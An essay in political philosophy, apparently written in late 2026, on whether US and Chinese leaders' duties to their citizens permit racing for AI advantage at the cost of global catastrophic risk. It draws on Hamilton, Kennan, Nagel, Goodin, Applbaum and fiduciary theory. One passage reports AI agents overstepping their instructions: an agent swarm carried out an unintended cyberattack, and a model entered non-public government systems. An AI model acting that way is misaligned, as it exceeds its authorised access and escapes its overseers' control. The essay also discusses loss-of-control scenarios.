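# The duties of national leaders who choose whether to race for AI advantage

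## What choice do national leaders face, and what do they say their office requires?

Presidents, premiers and their officials use power on behalf of other people, and most of us think this matters morally. A head of government may tax strangers or send soldiers into danger, which no private person may do, and owes the country's citizens a loyalty that a private person does not. Philosophers use the term "role morality" for the duties and permissions that come with a position, such as head of government, judge or doctor.

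The United States and China lead the world in AI, and their leaders must decide how hard to push for AI advantage, meaning a lead over rivals in AI and in the military, economic and political power it brings. Racing means speeding up one's own country's frontier AI (its most advanced systems) to get ahead of rivals, and refusing limits that would slow it. Restraint means accepting limits on frontier AI for the sake of safety. It can be unilateral, or conditional on rivals doing the same. Public debate usually understates how much this distinction matters. The most common objection to slowing down, that China would carry on regardless, has little force against an agreement that also binds China, provided someone can check that China complies.

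Many of the people who build frontier AI believe it could cause a global catastrophe. If they are right, the choice to race is more than a matter of industrial and defence policy, because a leader who races on behalf of citizens also risks their lives and the lives of people in every other country.

### What governments decide and what companies decide

In the United States, private companies build frontier AI and make most of the decisions that set its pace, such as how soon to train the next model and whether to release it. President Donald Trump has mostly let them decide. He revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and six months later his administration published a plan for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. An executive order of June 2026 let companies choose whether the government reviews their new models (Garekar, 2026,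 *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

David Sacks, the investor who used to be Trump's chief adviser on AI, thinks this is as it should be. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, Sacks replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models was free to hold them back and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is plainly right that a single company can do this, but Amodei's point was that one company stopping alone is not enough, because its competitors would carry on. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, safety standards coordinated by democratic governments, and negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China. Only governments can conduct those negotiations or compel an unwilling company to slow down.

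Leaders also have more power over the companies than the few AI laws suggest. In June 2026 the White House blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety law to rely on, so it used export-control law. An American president who lets the companies set the pace of AI is therefore making a decision, and he can be asked to justify it.

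Governments also have more familiar ways to race. They can spend money, as India, which is well behind the two leading countries, did in 2024 when it launched a programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees for computing capacity, start-ups and training. They can build AI into their armed forces, as the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, proposed on 30 September 2026 when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. They can also hold back a rival. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules that further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, a new chip rule took effect on the day Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Export controls widen a country's lead by slowing its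 rival without speeding up development at home, and a government could in principle use that lead to proceed more cautiously.

Leaders who choose restraint have options that range from mild to drastic. The mild ones include testing new models before release and setting up a telephone line for emergencies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is at the drastic end. According to Common Dreams, an advocacy news site, the bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

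Xi's options differ from Trump's. China's approach is more centralised, with national plans and strict rules on content and algorithms. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), it puts more weight on cheap, openly shared models and on getting AI into factories than on reaching human-level AI first. Xi has more direct control over AI companies than Trump does, and may define winning differently.

### Why a lead looks valuable and why control could fail

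The first argument for a lead is defence. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that AI-based cyberattacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Military planners expect speed to matter greatly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Another argument is money, which Trump counts in trillions of dollars. The most ambitious argument concerns AI that does AI research. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that coming models could automate that research, improve themselves, and speed up work on biology and weapons. If so, a country a few months ahead might use its lead to pull further ahead, and the country in second place might never catch up. That last step is conjecture,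 and much of the race's urgency depends on it. A national lead also does not automatically belong to the nation's citizens. Some critics, such as the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, expect no superintelligence and instead fear what the people who control existing systems will do with them.

The prospect of self-improving AI also raises the possibility of loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems. If AI systems take over designing their successors, each generation can be more capable than the last, and the process may end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. People would then have to supervise systems whose plans they could not follow, and they might be unable to correct those systems if they pursued something their makers did not intend. Wang finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity would keep control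 of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within ten years. These are personal judgments, and nobody has a method for checking them. Some much smaller incidents occurred in 2026. In one, a swarm of AI agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, carried out a cyberattack that nobody had intended. In another, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise, though the company reported no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei, who feared that such a swarm of agents could take over the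 entire internet within six to twelve months. The incidents are good evidence that agents will go beyond their instructions and that their makers do not always notice in time, but much weaker evidence that humans will permanently lose control of AI. The case for that still rests on forecasts about systems that do not exist yet.

The word "superintelligence" has two meanings in this debate. Trump suggested to the UN General Assembly on 22 September that it might be a better name for AI, because "artificial" makes it sound unreal, as Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports. His officials now call all AI "SI", so when they speak of leading the world in superintelligence they mean the AI that exists today, whereas Sanders and Wang mean far more powerful AI that might come.

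### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI within trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he urged at the White House on 24 September that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two sides had agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The next round was set for November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

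The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said both leaders had chosen the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The gaps in substance are larger than this difference in name. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public document explained who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warns that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

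Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is the most concrete result of the meeting, but Bessent is the only source for it. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

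These talks have not required either country to give up any of its AI advantage. A warning channel does not slow any laboratory's work, and Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Both governments have so far practised only restraint that lets them keep racing at full speed. The moral question gets difficult only when a safety measure would require giving up some of the lead.

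### What leaders say they owe, and to whom

The politicians in this debate give their reasons in interviews and posts. None has set out a theory of public office, so readers have to infer from each reason which duty the speaker has in mind. Four duties come up often.

The first duty leaders cite is to keep the nation ahead of its rival. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, among others, backed it. When reporters in Ireland asked Trump about it, he said, "Whoever wins with AI, wins." He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. On 20 November, back from Shenzhen and having just announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, he repeated the line using the new term, "whoever wins SI wins", and told reporters to remember it (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said the same day, "We must stay ahead".

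Vice President JD Vance had expressed a more hesitant version of the same view in May 2025. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him whether the US government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He accepted for the sake of argument that the danger was real, but still doubted that the country could stop. His argument applies only to a unilateral pause, and leaves open what he would say if China offered to stop too.

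Much of what Trump said in Shenzhen rests on a duty to make citizens prosperous. He told the other APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States did not want to destroy the technology's potential. He added, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) also reports his vow to block such regulation. He was milder with Fox News after the summit, but his support for safety rules still depended on their economic cost. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and that he could accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

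Sanders and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, appeal to a duty to protect people from the technology itself. In September Sanders compared the industry's proposal to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff, and said that Trump and Xi must negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence. In late November, after Wang's essay and midterm elections that went badly for Trump's party, he asked, if leading scientists feared a catastrophe, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" He called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI development. Ansari wanted the same, along with a ban on superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027. A treaty with Xi would make restraint conditional, whereas a pause by act of Congress would be unilateral, at least at first, since nothing in the published descriptions of Sanders's bill makes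 the pause depend on China. He seems to want both, and they need different defences. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, proposes stopping the training of new frontier models at once, then negotiating with China to make the halt international.

Trump has answered people who invoke this duty by denying the danger. In Doonbeg he said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the warnings were a hoax and that robots were not going to take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them, and Sacks suggested that rules would protect the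 established companies from newer rivals. That may well be part of the motive, but a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, so a president cannot judge whether the warning is true from the motive alone. If Trump is wrong about the danger, he has been imposing a risk without ever arguing that he was entitled to.

Xi has spoken the most about a duty beyond his own nation. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He did not name the United States. Four months later, in November, press reports set the line beside Trump's APEC remarks, which can make it look like a reply. In the same speech, Xi offered to help developing countries build up their own AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". When he met Trump on 19 November, he asked that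 the two countries jointly guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

This should be taken only with care as evidence of what Xi thinks he owes to foreigners. A country in second place gains from rules that hold back the country in first, and openly shared models win China customers and friends. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent believes China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, which would give Beijing a practical reason to dislike a solo performance. The American side also talks about responsibility. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two nations had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities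 of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say to whom the responsibilities were owed, or what should happen if competition and responsibility could not be reconciled.

### Three claims about the mandate

Behind these remarks are three different claims about what a leader's mandate contains:

- The mandate requires a leader to seek the greatest AI advantage that the country can get.
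- The mandate permits a leader to accept a risk of worldwide catastrophe for the sake of that advantage.
- The mandate allows a leader to give up some AI advantage in order to make the world safer.

If a leader's mandate requires the greatest advantage, and no country can get it without some risk to the whole world, then the mandate must also permit that risk, since nobody can have a duty to do what they are forbidden to do. Such a mandate must also rule out trading any of the lead for safety. The claim that the mandate permits the risk is weaker, because someone who accepts it could believe that a president may equally decline the risk, in which case the office leaves the matter to the president's judgment. Anyone who rejects the permission must also reject the requirement, unless a country can win the race without endangering anyone else.

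The claim about giving up advantage is ambiguous because the country's own citizens also live in the world the leader would be making safer. A limit on AI that lowers the chance of catastrophe protects them along with everyone else, so a leader who accepts it may be giving up the lead for their sake. The harder case is a limit that, on balance, harms the citizens and benefits only people abroad.

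Few of the speakers make statements that all fit a single claim. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" sounds like a claim that his office requires him to race, but he also says he would accept moderate regulation. These statements are consistent only if the regulation he has in mind would not reduce the United States' lead.

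## Why would holding office change what a person may do?

Suppose a private citizen could make her family rich and safe by running an experiment that had a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone in the neighbouring towns. Nearly everyone would say she may not run it, however much she loves her family. If a president may accept a similar risk to the whole world for the sake of American AI advantage, something about the office has to explain the difference. Statesmen and philosophers have offered several explanations, but none had AI in mind. Applying their arguments to a president deciding whether to race means extending them, and some of the writers might have objected.

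### Governments as agents

In 1793, when revolutionary France was at war with Britain, President George Washington proclaimed that the United States would stay neutral. Critics called this ungrateful because France had helped the Americans win their independence. Alexander Hamilton, Washington's Treasury secretary, defended the decision in newspaper essays signed "Pacificus". In *No. IV*, he accepted that one person may sacrifice his own interests to help another, but thought that a government can rarely justify doing the same. A government's decisions affect millions of living people and most future generations, he argued, and their effects last longer than those of an individual's decisions. He added in a note that rulers "are only trustees for the happiness and interest of their nation".

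George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), "Government is an agent, not a principal." He compared a government to a lawyer or a doctor, who looks after the interests of a client or patient but not the person's conscience. He thought a government needs no moral justification for pursuing the nation's military security, the integrity of its political life and the well-being of its people.

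Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. A president uses power and wealth that belong to the citizens.
2. Someone who manages what belongs to others may not give it away to outsiders.
3. A lead in AI is one of the things that a president manages for the citizens.
4. So a president may not give up any of that lead for the benefit of foreigners.

(The law calls such a manager a fiduciary, and has detailed rules about what one owes.)

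Hamilton was discussing gratitude, so his rule against giving away other people's property applies to gifts. In the same essay he called faith and justice between nations "most necessary and sacred" and said that a nation should follow its own interest only "as far as justice and good faith permit". If it is unjust to expose foreigners to a chance of catastrophe, then a president who accepts a limit on frontier AI to spare them is fulfilling a duty rather than giving a gift, and the rule does not apply. Hamilton did not say what justice requires when the harm is only a risk, which is the hardest part of the question.

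Hamilton used the argument to try to keep his country out of a dangerous contest. In a later Pacificus essay, he wrote that even unlimited trading privileges from France would not have been worth the hazards of war. Kennan excused governments from moral reproach only if they conceived of their security "reasonably, not extravagantly" and granted that their rivals' security needs were as legitimate as their own. He thought preventing a major war and the ruin of the natural environment should come before the rivalry with Moscow. He argued that, short of nuclear war, the worst the Soviets could do to Americans would be a far smaller tragedy than either. A president who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously could likewise put preventing it before the rivalry with China, provided he also believes that a Chinese lead would be the smaller tragedy.

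An agent's permissions are also limited to those that the people he acts for have themselves. A client cannot authorise her lawyer to burn down a competitor's warehouse, because she has no right to burn it down herself. If no American may expose a stranger in Kenya to a serious chance of death in order to become richer, then all Americans together cannot authorise their president to do it for them. They can authorise him to defend them, because they have a right to defend themselves. A president who races because he fears an attack therefore has a better claim to be acting as their agent than one who races for Trump's "trillions of dollars of value", although a right of self-defence does not obviously include a right to endanger bystanders.

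A defender of the presidency could reply that this argument rules out too much. Governments tax and conscript people, and no citizen may do either to a neighbour. If a government's permissions could come only from its citizens, taxation would be robbery. So either most of what governments do is wrong, or some of their permissions have another source.

### Nagel on what institutions can justify

In *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel begins with the obligations that people accept when they take office. An official who agrees to serve a particular group has less freedom to consider other people's interests, and some officials conclude that they must consider only the national interest. Nagel replies that nobody can take on such an absolute obligation. A soldier cannot bind himself to obey every order, and a man who signs a contract as a Mafia hit man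 does not acquire a duty to kill gamblers who fail to pay their debts. A secretary of defense has the power to kill thousands of people only because of her office, but that does not make her duties to her country the only limits on how she may use that power.

Obligations of this kind explain why officials must do certain things, but not why they may do things that would be wrong for anyone else. To explain that, Nagel distinguishes two concerns within morality, one with what happens and one with what one is doing. In private life the second is prominent. We must not harm or coerce people, even for good ends, but otherwise we are mostly free to live our own lives and favour our own friends. Institutions have no private lives to protect and exist to serve large numbers of people, so Nagel argues that when we apply the same morality to them directly, results count for more and the demand for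 impartiality is stricter.

Nagel's main example is taxation. If someone who earns $2,000 a year points a gun at someone who earns $100,000 and takes his wallet, that is robbery. If the government takes part of the richer person's salary and spends it on food and health care for the poorer one, that is taxation, and Nagel thinks it is legitimate even though the government also threatens force. Conscription works the same way. If a gang is robbing us both and you would rather hand over your money than fight, I may not force you to help me fight them off, but a legislature may sometimes force you into an army.

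Nagel argues that the legislature has authority because it answers to voters at regular intervals and a constitution protects individuals' rights against it. He does not rest this authority on consent, and he calls it "a desperate measure" to claim that everyone who is drafted has agreed to it by voting. Officials who forget these checks can come to believe that their role permits whatever gets results, which Nagel considers a serious mistake.

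On this account a president has considerable authority over Americans. He may, with Congress, tax them to pay for data centres, or compel a company to hand over a model for testing. But a catastrophe would also kill people in other countries, who cannot vote him out and get little protection from American courts against his actions. The features that make taxation legitimate are therefore missing from the relationship between a president and most of the people he would put at risk. Nagel says that states may favour their own populations, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world". He gives no method for deciding when the cost is too high, but an appreciable chance of killing much of humanity must be near the top of any scale of such costs.

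Nagel's emphasis on results could also help defend a president who races. Max Weber and Hans Morgenthau, two realists, also thought that a statesman must answer for consequences. If getting ahead of China were the best way to prevent a catastrophe, public morality as Nagel describes it might permit fairly ruthless methods of doing so. But only a president who has asked how racing affects the risk can use this defence. Trump cannot easily use it, because he has called the warnings a hoax.

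Nagel also thinks that punishing politicians who take bribes encourages the idea that an official who gains nothing personally has done nothing wrong. A president could refuse every gift from the AI industry and still wrongly risk other people's lives. An official can sometimes fairly blame a bad institution for part of what he did, but Nagel thinks this excuse becomes less plausible as the official's power and independence increase. Presidents and premiers would therefore have about the weakest claim to it of anyone in government.

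### Why states look after their own

Nagel largely assumes that a state may favour its own people. The political theorist Robert Goodin tried to explain why. He distinguishes general duties, which we have toward everyone, from special duties, which we have only toward particular people, such as our children or our pupils. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* says that special obligations give people agent-relative reasons, which depend on who they are. A president's reason to protect Americans in particular is agent-relative, while the reason to prevent suffering anywhere is agent-neutral because everyone has it.

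People usually assume that a special duty is a duty to treat someone especially well. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, shows that this is often false of fellow citizens. He uses long-established principles of law as a rough guide to our settled moral views, and finds that in several ways a state must treat foreigners better:

- It may conscript its own citizens even if they live abroad, but it may not conscript foreigners, even if they live within its borders.
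- It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but it may not do this to foreigners on a river that crosses the border.
- It may let a factory emit fumes that harm its own citizens, but not if the fumes drift into another country and do similar damage there.

Goodin concedes that law matches morality imperfectly, but these examples are still hard to reconcile with the view that a leader's duties to citizens always come first. The river and the fumes are closer to the AI case than foreign aid is, because in both of them one country creates a danger that another suffers. If the comparison is fair, a government may have more freedom to risk its own citizens' safety than that of foreigners.

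Goodin argues that special duties to citizens are a way of dividing up the duties that everyone owes to everyone. All the doctors in a hospital should want all the patients to recover, but patients do better if each has a particular doctor than if every doctor spends a few minutes a day on each of them. Similarly, people are better protected if each state is responsible for the people within its borders. On this view, a president's loyalty to Americans is proper, but its authority comes from a worldwide arrangement that is supposed to work for everyone. Goodin therefore thinks that when the arrangement leaves people out, as it does refugees, who have no state to protect them, other states have a duty to step in.

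AI could leave almost everybody without a government able to protect them from it. Kenya's government might do everything its citizens could ask and still be unable to protect them from a system that escaped human control in California or Hangzhou. With respect to this one danger, Kenyans are in much the same position as refugees, who have no state to protect them. If Goodin is right about where special duties come from, responsibility for protecting Kenyans returns to whoever is able to do it, mainly the governments of the United States and China. A president could not then say that protecting Kenyans is Kenya's job, since Kenya was given that job because it could look after them.

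An American president might reply that he would do his own job badly if he took on everyone else's. That is a sensible argument about schools or hospitals in Kenya, which he knows little about and cannot easily run, but it is less convincing about frontier AI. He does not need to know anything about Kenya to stop an American company from endangering Kenyans, and the measures that protect them would mostly protect Americans too.

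Some people will object that patriotism is a bond between people, and that Goodin has turned it into an administrative convenience. Goodin acknowledges this worry and retells William Godwin's story of a burning house in which you can save either a great public benefactor or your own mother. Godwin thought you should save the benefactor, and few readers have agreed. But Goodin doubts that the kind of attachment people have to their mothers supports much favouritism among millions of compatriots who have never met. That seems right about presidents in particular, because a president has been assigned responsibility for certain people, whereas a son who saw his mother as one of his assigned cases would have misunderstood their relationship.

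### Rivals without a judge

A president might also defend racing by pointing out that he is one of two contestants. In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer argues for acquittal, even if she suspects her client is guilty, and the prosecutor argues for conviction. We tolerate this one-sidedness because we expect it to produce better verdicts than if each lawyer tried to act as the judge. By the same reasoning, an American president could attend only to American interests, and China's leader only to Chinese ones, because the world does well enough when each government pushes hard for its own people.

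In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examines this kind of argument in law, business and government. People who make it may be claiming any of three things. The boldest claim is that results are better when everyone zealously pursues a narrow aim than when everyone takes the broad view, as some people believe of competitive markets. A more cautious claim is that zeal is best once others are zealous, although results might be better still if nobody were. People often defend training soldiers this way. The most modest claim is that the system adequately neutralises the harm partisans do.

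Vance's worry about pausing alone fits the cautious claim. Anyone who relies on that claim admits that it might be better if neither country raced.

Whichever claim they choose, defenders of an adversary system have to explain how one-sided effort leads to a good result. This is easy to explain in a courtroom, where a judge can exclude evidence and punish lawyers who cheat, both sides must follow rules that neither wrote, and a higher court can reverse a bad verdict. The United States and China have nothing like this for AI. No court can make either country slow down, and neither can the warning channel they agreed on in September.

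In the AI race, the nearest thing to a judge is the balance of power, since each side may hesitate to attack if the other can retaliate. But the threat of retaliation cannot directly deter a loss of control over an AI system, because nobody chooses to lose control. The fear of falling behind also gives each side a reason to spend less time on testing. Nobody could appeal the outcome afterwards. The lawyers in a trial represent the people whose fate it mainly decides, whereas neither contestant in the race represents countries such as Brazil or Kenya, which it would also affect.

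The fact that a system works well does not automatically justify what people do within it. Applbaum points out that a society may benefit when people hold conflicting beliefs, but that this gives nobody a good reason to adopt a false one. He makes a related point with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone pursues his own advantage, and people cheat and poison one another whenever they can get away with it. In Roland, everyone appoints a trustee to do these things on his behalf. The same people suffer the same harms, but they are all proud of their virtue because each is faithfully serving someone else. A president who would never endanger strangers to enrich himself, but feels honourable when he does it to enrich his voters, is reasoning as the people of Roland do.

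Applbaum concludes that institutions and their roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. People sometimes try to justify such an act by describing it in the language of the role. A lawyer who deliberately causes a jury to believe something false may call it zealous advocacy, but she has still deceived them. Officials likewise speak of winning or staying ahead. Those descriptions may be accurate, but if the warnings about AI are correct, the officials are also exposing several billion people to a chance of being killed, and renaming the policy does not answer anyone who objects to that risk.

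Applbaum also distinguishes two excuses that people often confuse. One is that if I don't do it, someone else will, and the other is that someone else will do something worse. In his example of a politician who smears an opponent, the first may be true but justifies little, and the second would justify a lot but is false. Defenders of the AI race use both. America has little reason to build dangerous AI just because China would build it anyway. Kennan wrote that "Without the power to compel change, there is no responsibility for its absence", which may excuse a president for what happens in Chinese laboratories but not for what he permits in American ones. If China would build it more dangerously, America has a much better reason, but one that doesn't depend on holding office. A private person who could prevent a disaster only by running a smaller risk would have the same reason to run it.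 A president who argues this way is no longer relying on his role and has to defend a prediction about China.

### Does a role bind by itself?

A president could answer more simply that putting America first is the job he took. The philosopher Michael Hardimon defended a careful version of this idea in *Role Obligations* (1994). He argued that institutional roles carry real moral requirements, which are determined by the role's function and get their force from the role itself. People who accept a position therefore cannot keep its powers and drop the duties they dislike. Hardimon added the condition that the role must be one people would find acceptable on reflection.

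A. John Simmons disagreed in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996). An institution can attach duties to any position, but in his view this is morally neutral. The duties bind someone only if there is a reason from outside the institution, such as a promise or the good the institution does.

Applbaum opens his book with Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson kept the post through the Revolution, executed the king, and went on to execute the members of each political faction as it fell. He did what his role required, with great professionalism, for whoever was in charge. If the role alone could create moral duties, it would be hard to explain what was wrong with this. Hardimon can rightly answer that many of those killings would fail the test of reflection. But then whether Sanson had a duty depends mostly on the test, and a person who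 applies it has to look beyond the role to what the role does to people. Simmons seems to have the stronger argument, at least about where the moral force comes from.

Presidents still have duties to their own citizens. An American president asks for votes and swears an oath, and Simmons could accept these as reasons, from outside the institution itself, for the duties of the office to bind him. But a promise can bind people only to do what they were already free to do. As Applbaum says of contract killers, a promise to wrong someone has no moral force. So if racing wrongs the people it endangers, no oath can make it a duty, and a president who says his office requires it must first show that it does not wrong them.

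Xi's case is different because he has never faced a competitive national election. If he has special duties to China's citizens, the most plausible external reason is that about 1.4 billion people cannot easily escape his decisions. People outside China cannot easily escape his decisions about frontier AI either.

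## Does loyalty to citizens require the greatest possible AI advantage?

A national leader may owe a special loyalty to the country's citizens, whether because he swore an oath to them or because they cannot escape his decisions. But centuries of court decisions on what people owe when they manage the affairs of others give little support to the idea that this loyalty requires him to get citizens the largest AI lead he can. That idea treats him like a lawyer whose loyalty means getting her client the largest settlement she can.

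### What a trustee owes

A man might leave his savings in a trust, with a family friend as trustee. The income supports his widow for life, and the capital then goes to his children. The trustee can do almost anything with the money, and the family would find it hard to check on her, so the law holds her to duties that people in ordinary business dealings do not have.

The duty of loyalty requires her to use the money for the family and not for herself. *The Public Trust* (Endicott 2018) explains this duty using the legal scholar Peter Birks's three degrees of altruism in private law. Everyone must avoid harming others. Some people must also improve another person's position. Only a fiduciary must do so disinterestedly, without using the power for her own benefit. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that such loyalty demands "something stricter than the morals of the marketplace", a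 line that *Theorizing Transnational Fiduciary Law* quotes as the ideal.

A rule against conflicts of interest backs up the duty of loyalty. If the trustee wants to buy the dead man's house from the trust, she normally needs the family's informed consent or a court's permission, even if she offers a fair price. Courts apply this rule without requiring proof that she cheated, because she controls most of the evidence and even an honest person may not notice her own bias.

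She also owes a duty of care, so she must inform herself, take advice where she lacks skill, and decide prudently. Finally, she must be impartial between the widow and the children. Shares that pay high dividends while losing their value would suit the widow but leave the children with little. She need not give everyone the same amount, but she must consider them all.

Loyalty doesn't require a trustee to make a family's fund as large as possible. It determines whose interests she must serve, but not how much risk she should take on their behalf, so even a perfectly loyal trustee can ruin the family by being reckless.

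### From Locke to the American presidency

The comparison between rulers and trustees is old. Cicero wrote that a government, like a trustee, must act for the benefit of the people in its care. In the 1680s the English philosopher John Locke called the power to make laws "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", and argued that the people could take it back from rulers who used it for other ends.

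In *"A Great Power of Attorney"* (2017), the American legal scholars Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman tried to turn this idea into constitutional law. They argued that the US Constitution is best understood as a kind of agency or fiduciary instrument, perhaps one resembling a power of attorney, which authorises one person to act for another. According to Sherry (2019), a critic, they started from the wording of such documents in the founding period and suggested that most Americans of the time knew them from experience. On this reading, officials would have an agent's duties. Law & Liberty's review of the book, *Getting to the Essence of the 1787 Document*, lists these as following instructions, acting in good faith, taking reasonable care, exercising the power personally and treating beneficiaries of the same class impartially.

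The US Constitution requires presidents to swear to "faithfully execute" their office and to take care that the laws be "faithfully executed". *Faithful Execution and Article II* (Kent, Leib and Shugerman, 2019) traces the history of such language and concludes that a president must stay within the powers of the office, carry out its duties with diligence and care, and not use it in bad faith for self-dealing, self-protection or other personal purposes. The paper also finds support for subordinating presidential power to the directions of Congress.

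Both accounts apply fairly clearly to AI, though neither was written with it in mind. If Congress passed the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced, and overrode a veto, a president would have to enforce the pause even if he thought it would give China the lead. A president who believes his duty is to win for America, whatever Congress decides, overlooks his duty to follow instructions.

### What the critics reject

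Many lawyers think this takes a figure of speech too literally. Davis, in *The false promise of fiduciary government* (2014), examined what happened when American courts and lawmakers tried the theory. A federal fraud statute protects the public's right to officials' "honest services", and in the 1970s prosecutors began to use it against much vaguer kinds of disloyalty than bribery. An appeals court held that a governor of Maryland could be liable for promoting laws that enriched his friends in the racetrack business, although prosecutors had not shown that he had any direct interest in it. The Supreme Court eventually limited the statute to bribes and kickbacks. Davis has little objection to narrow bans on self-dealing, but he thinks broad fiduciary duties work badly because nobody agrees on what they require.

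His other main objection is that politicians, unlike trustees, have no discrete group of beneficiaries and no single quantity to maximise. People usually take this as an argument against treating presidents as fiduciaries, but it is at least as strong an argument against the claim that a loyal president must maximise AI advantage. A pension fund manager can reasonably aim at money, since that is why the pensioners joined the fund. Americans want safety, work, health and freedom from their government, and they disagree about how to rank them. A president who maximises one quantity is setting priorities that they never agreed to.

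*Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (2020), by Bray and Miller, adds a historical objection. In 1789 trusts, agency and similar relationships had separate bodies of law, with different standards and remedies. Lawyers had not yet combined these into a general law of fiduciaries that the Constitution's drafters could have adopted. Bray and Miller also distrust the theory because it is so convenient. Some scholars used it to attack Barack Obama's health care law, and others later used it to accuse Donald Trump of self-dealing. Bray and Miller think Locke was using a metaphor when he described rulers as trustees. He left the people to judge their rulers, through elections or, in extreme cases, rebellion, and did not expect a court to supervise rulers as it would a trustee.

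These are good reasons to doubt that a judge could order a president to slow down AI. They matter much less to the moral question, because Bray and Miller accept that officials have a moral obligation to serve the people's interests. Leib and Galoob's *Fiduciary Political Theory* (2016) also points out that differences between private and public law are a problem only for theories that rely on an analogy between private fiduciaries and officials. A person could hold that anyone with great power over others owes them loyalty and care, and treat trustees as just one example.

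Endicott's criticism is more fundamental, because he doubts that citizens resemble the beneficiaries of a trust even morally. The widow and the children own something, and beneficiaries can sometimes end a trust and divide the money. "The citizens of France cannot wind up France and distribute the property," he writes. In his view, officials serve the good of a community, and that good cannot be reduced to a list of private interests. If he is right, the American lead in AI is one of many things that might help or harm the community, and a president has to judge which. It would then be misleading to think of the lead as an asset in which 340 million people hold shares and which the president must not let shrink.

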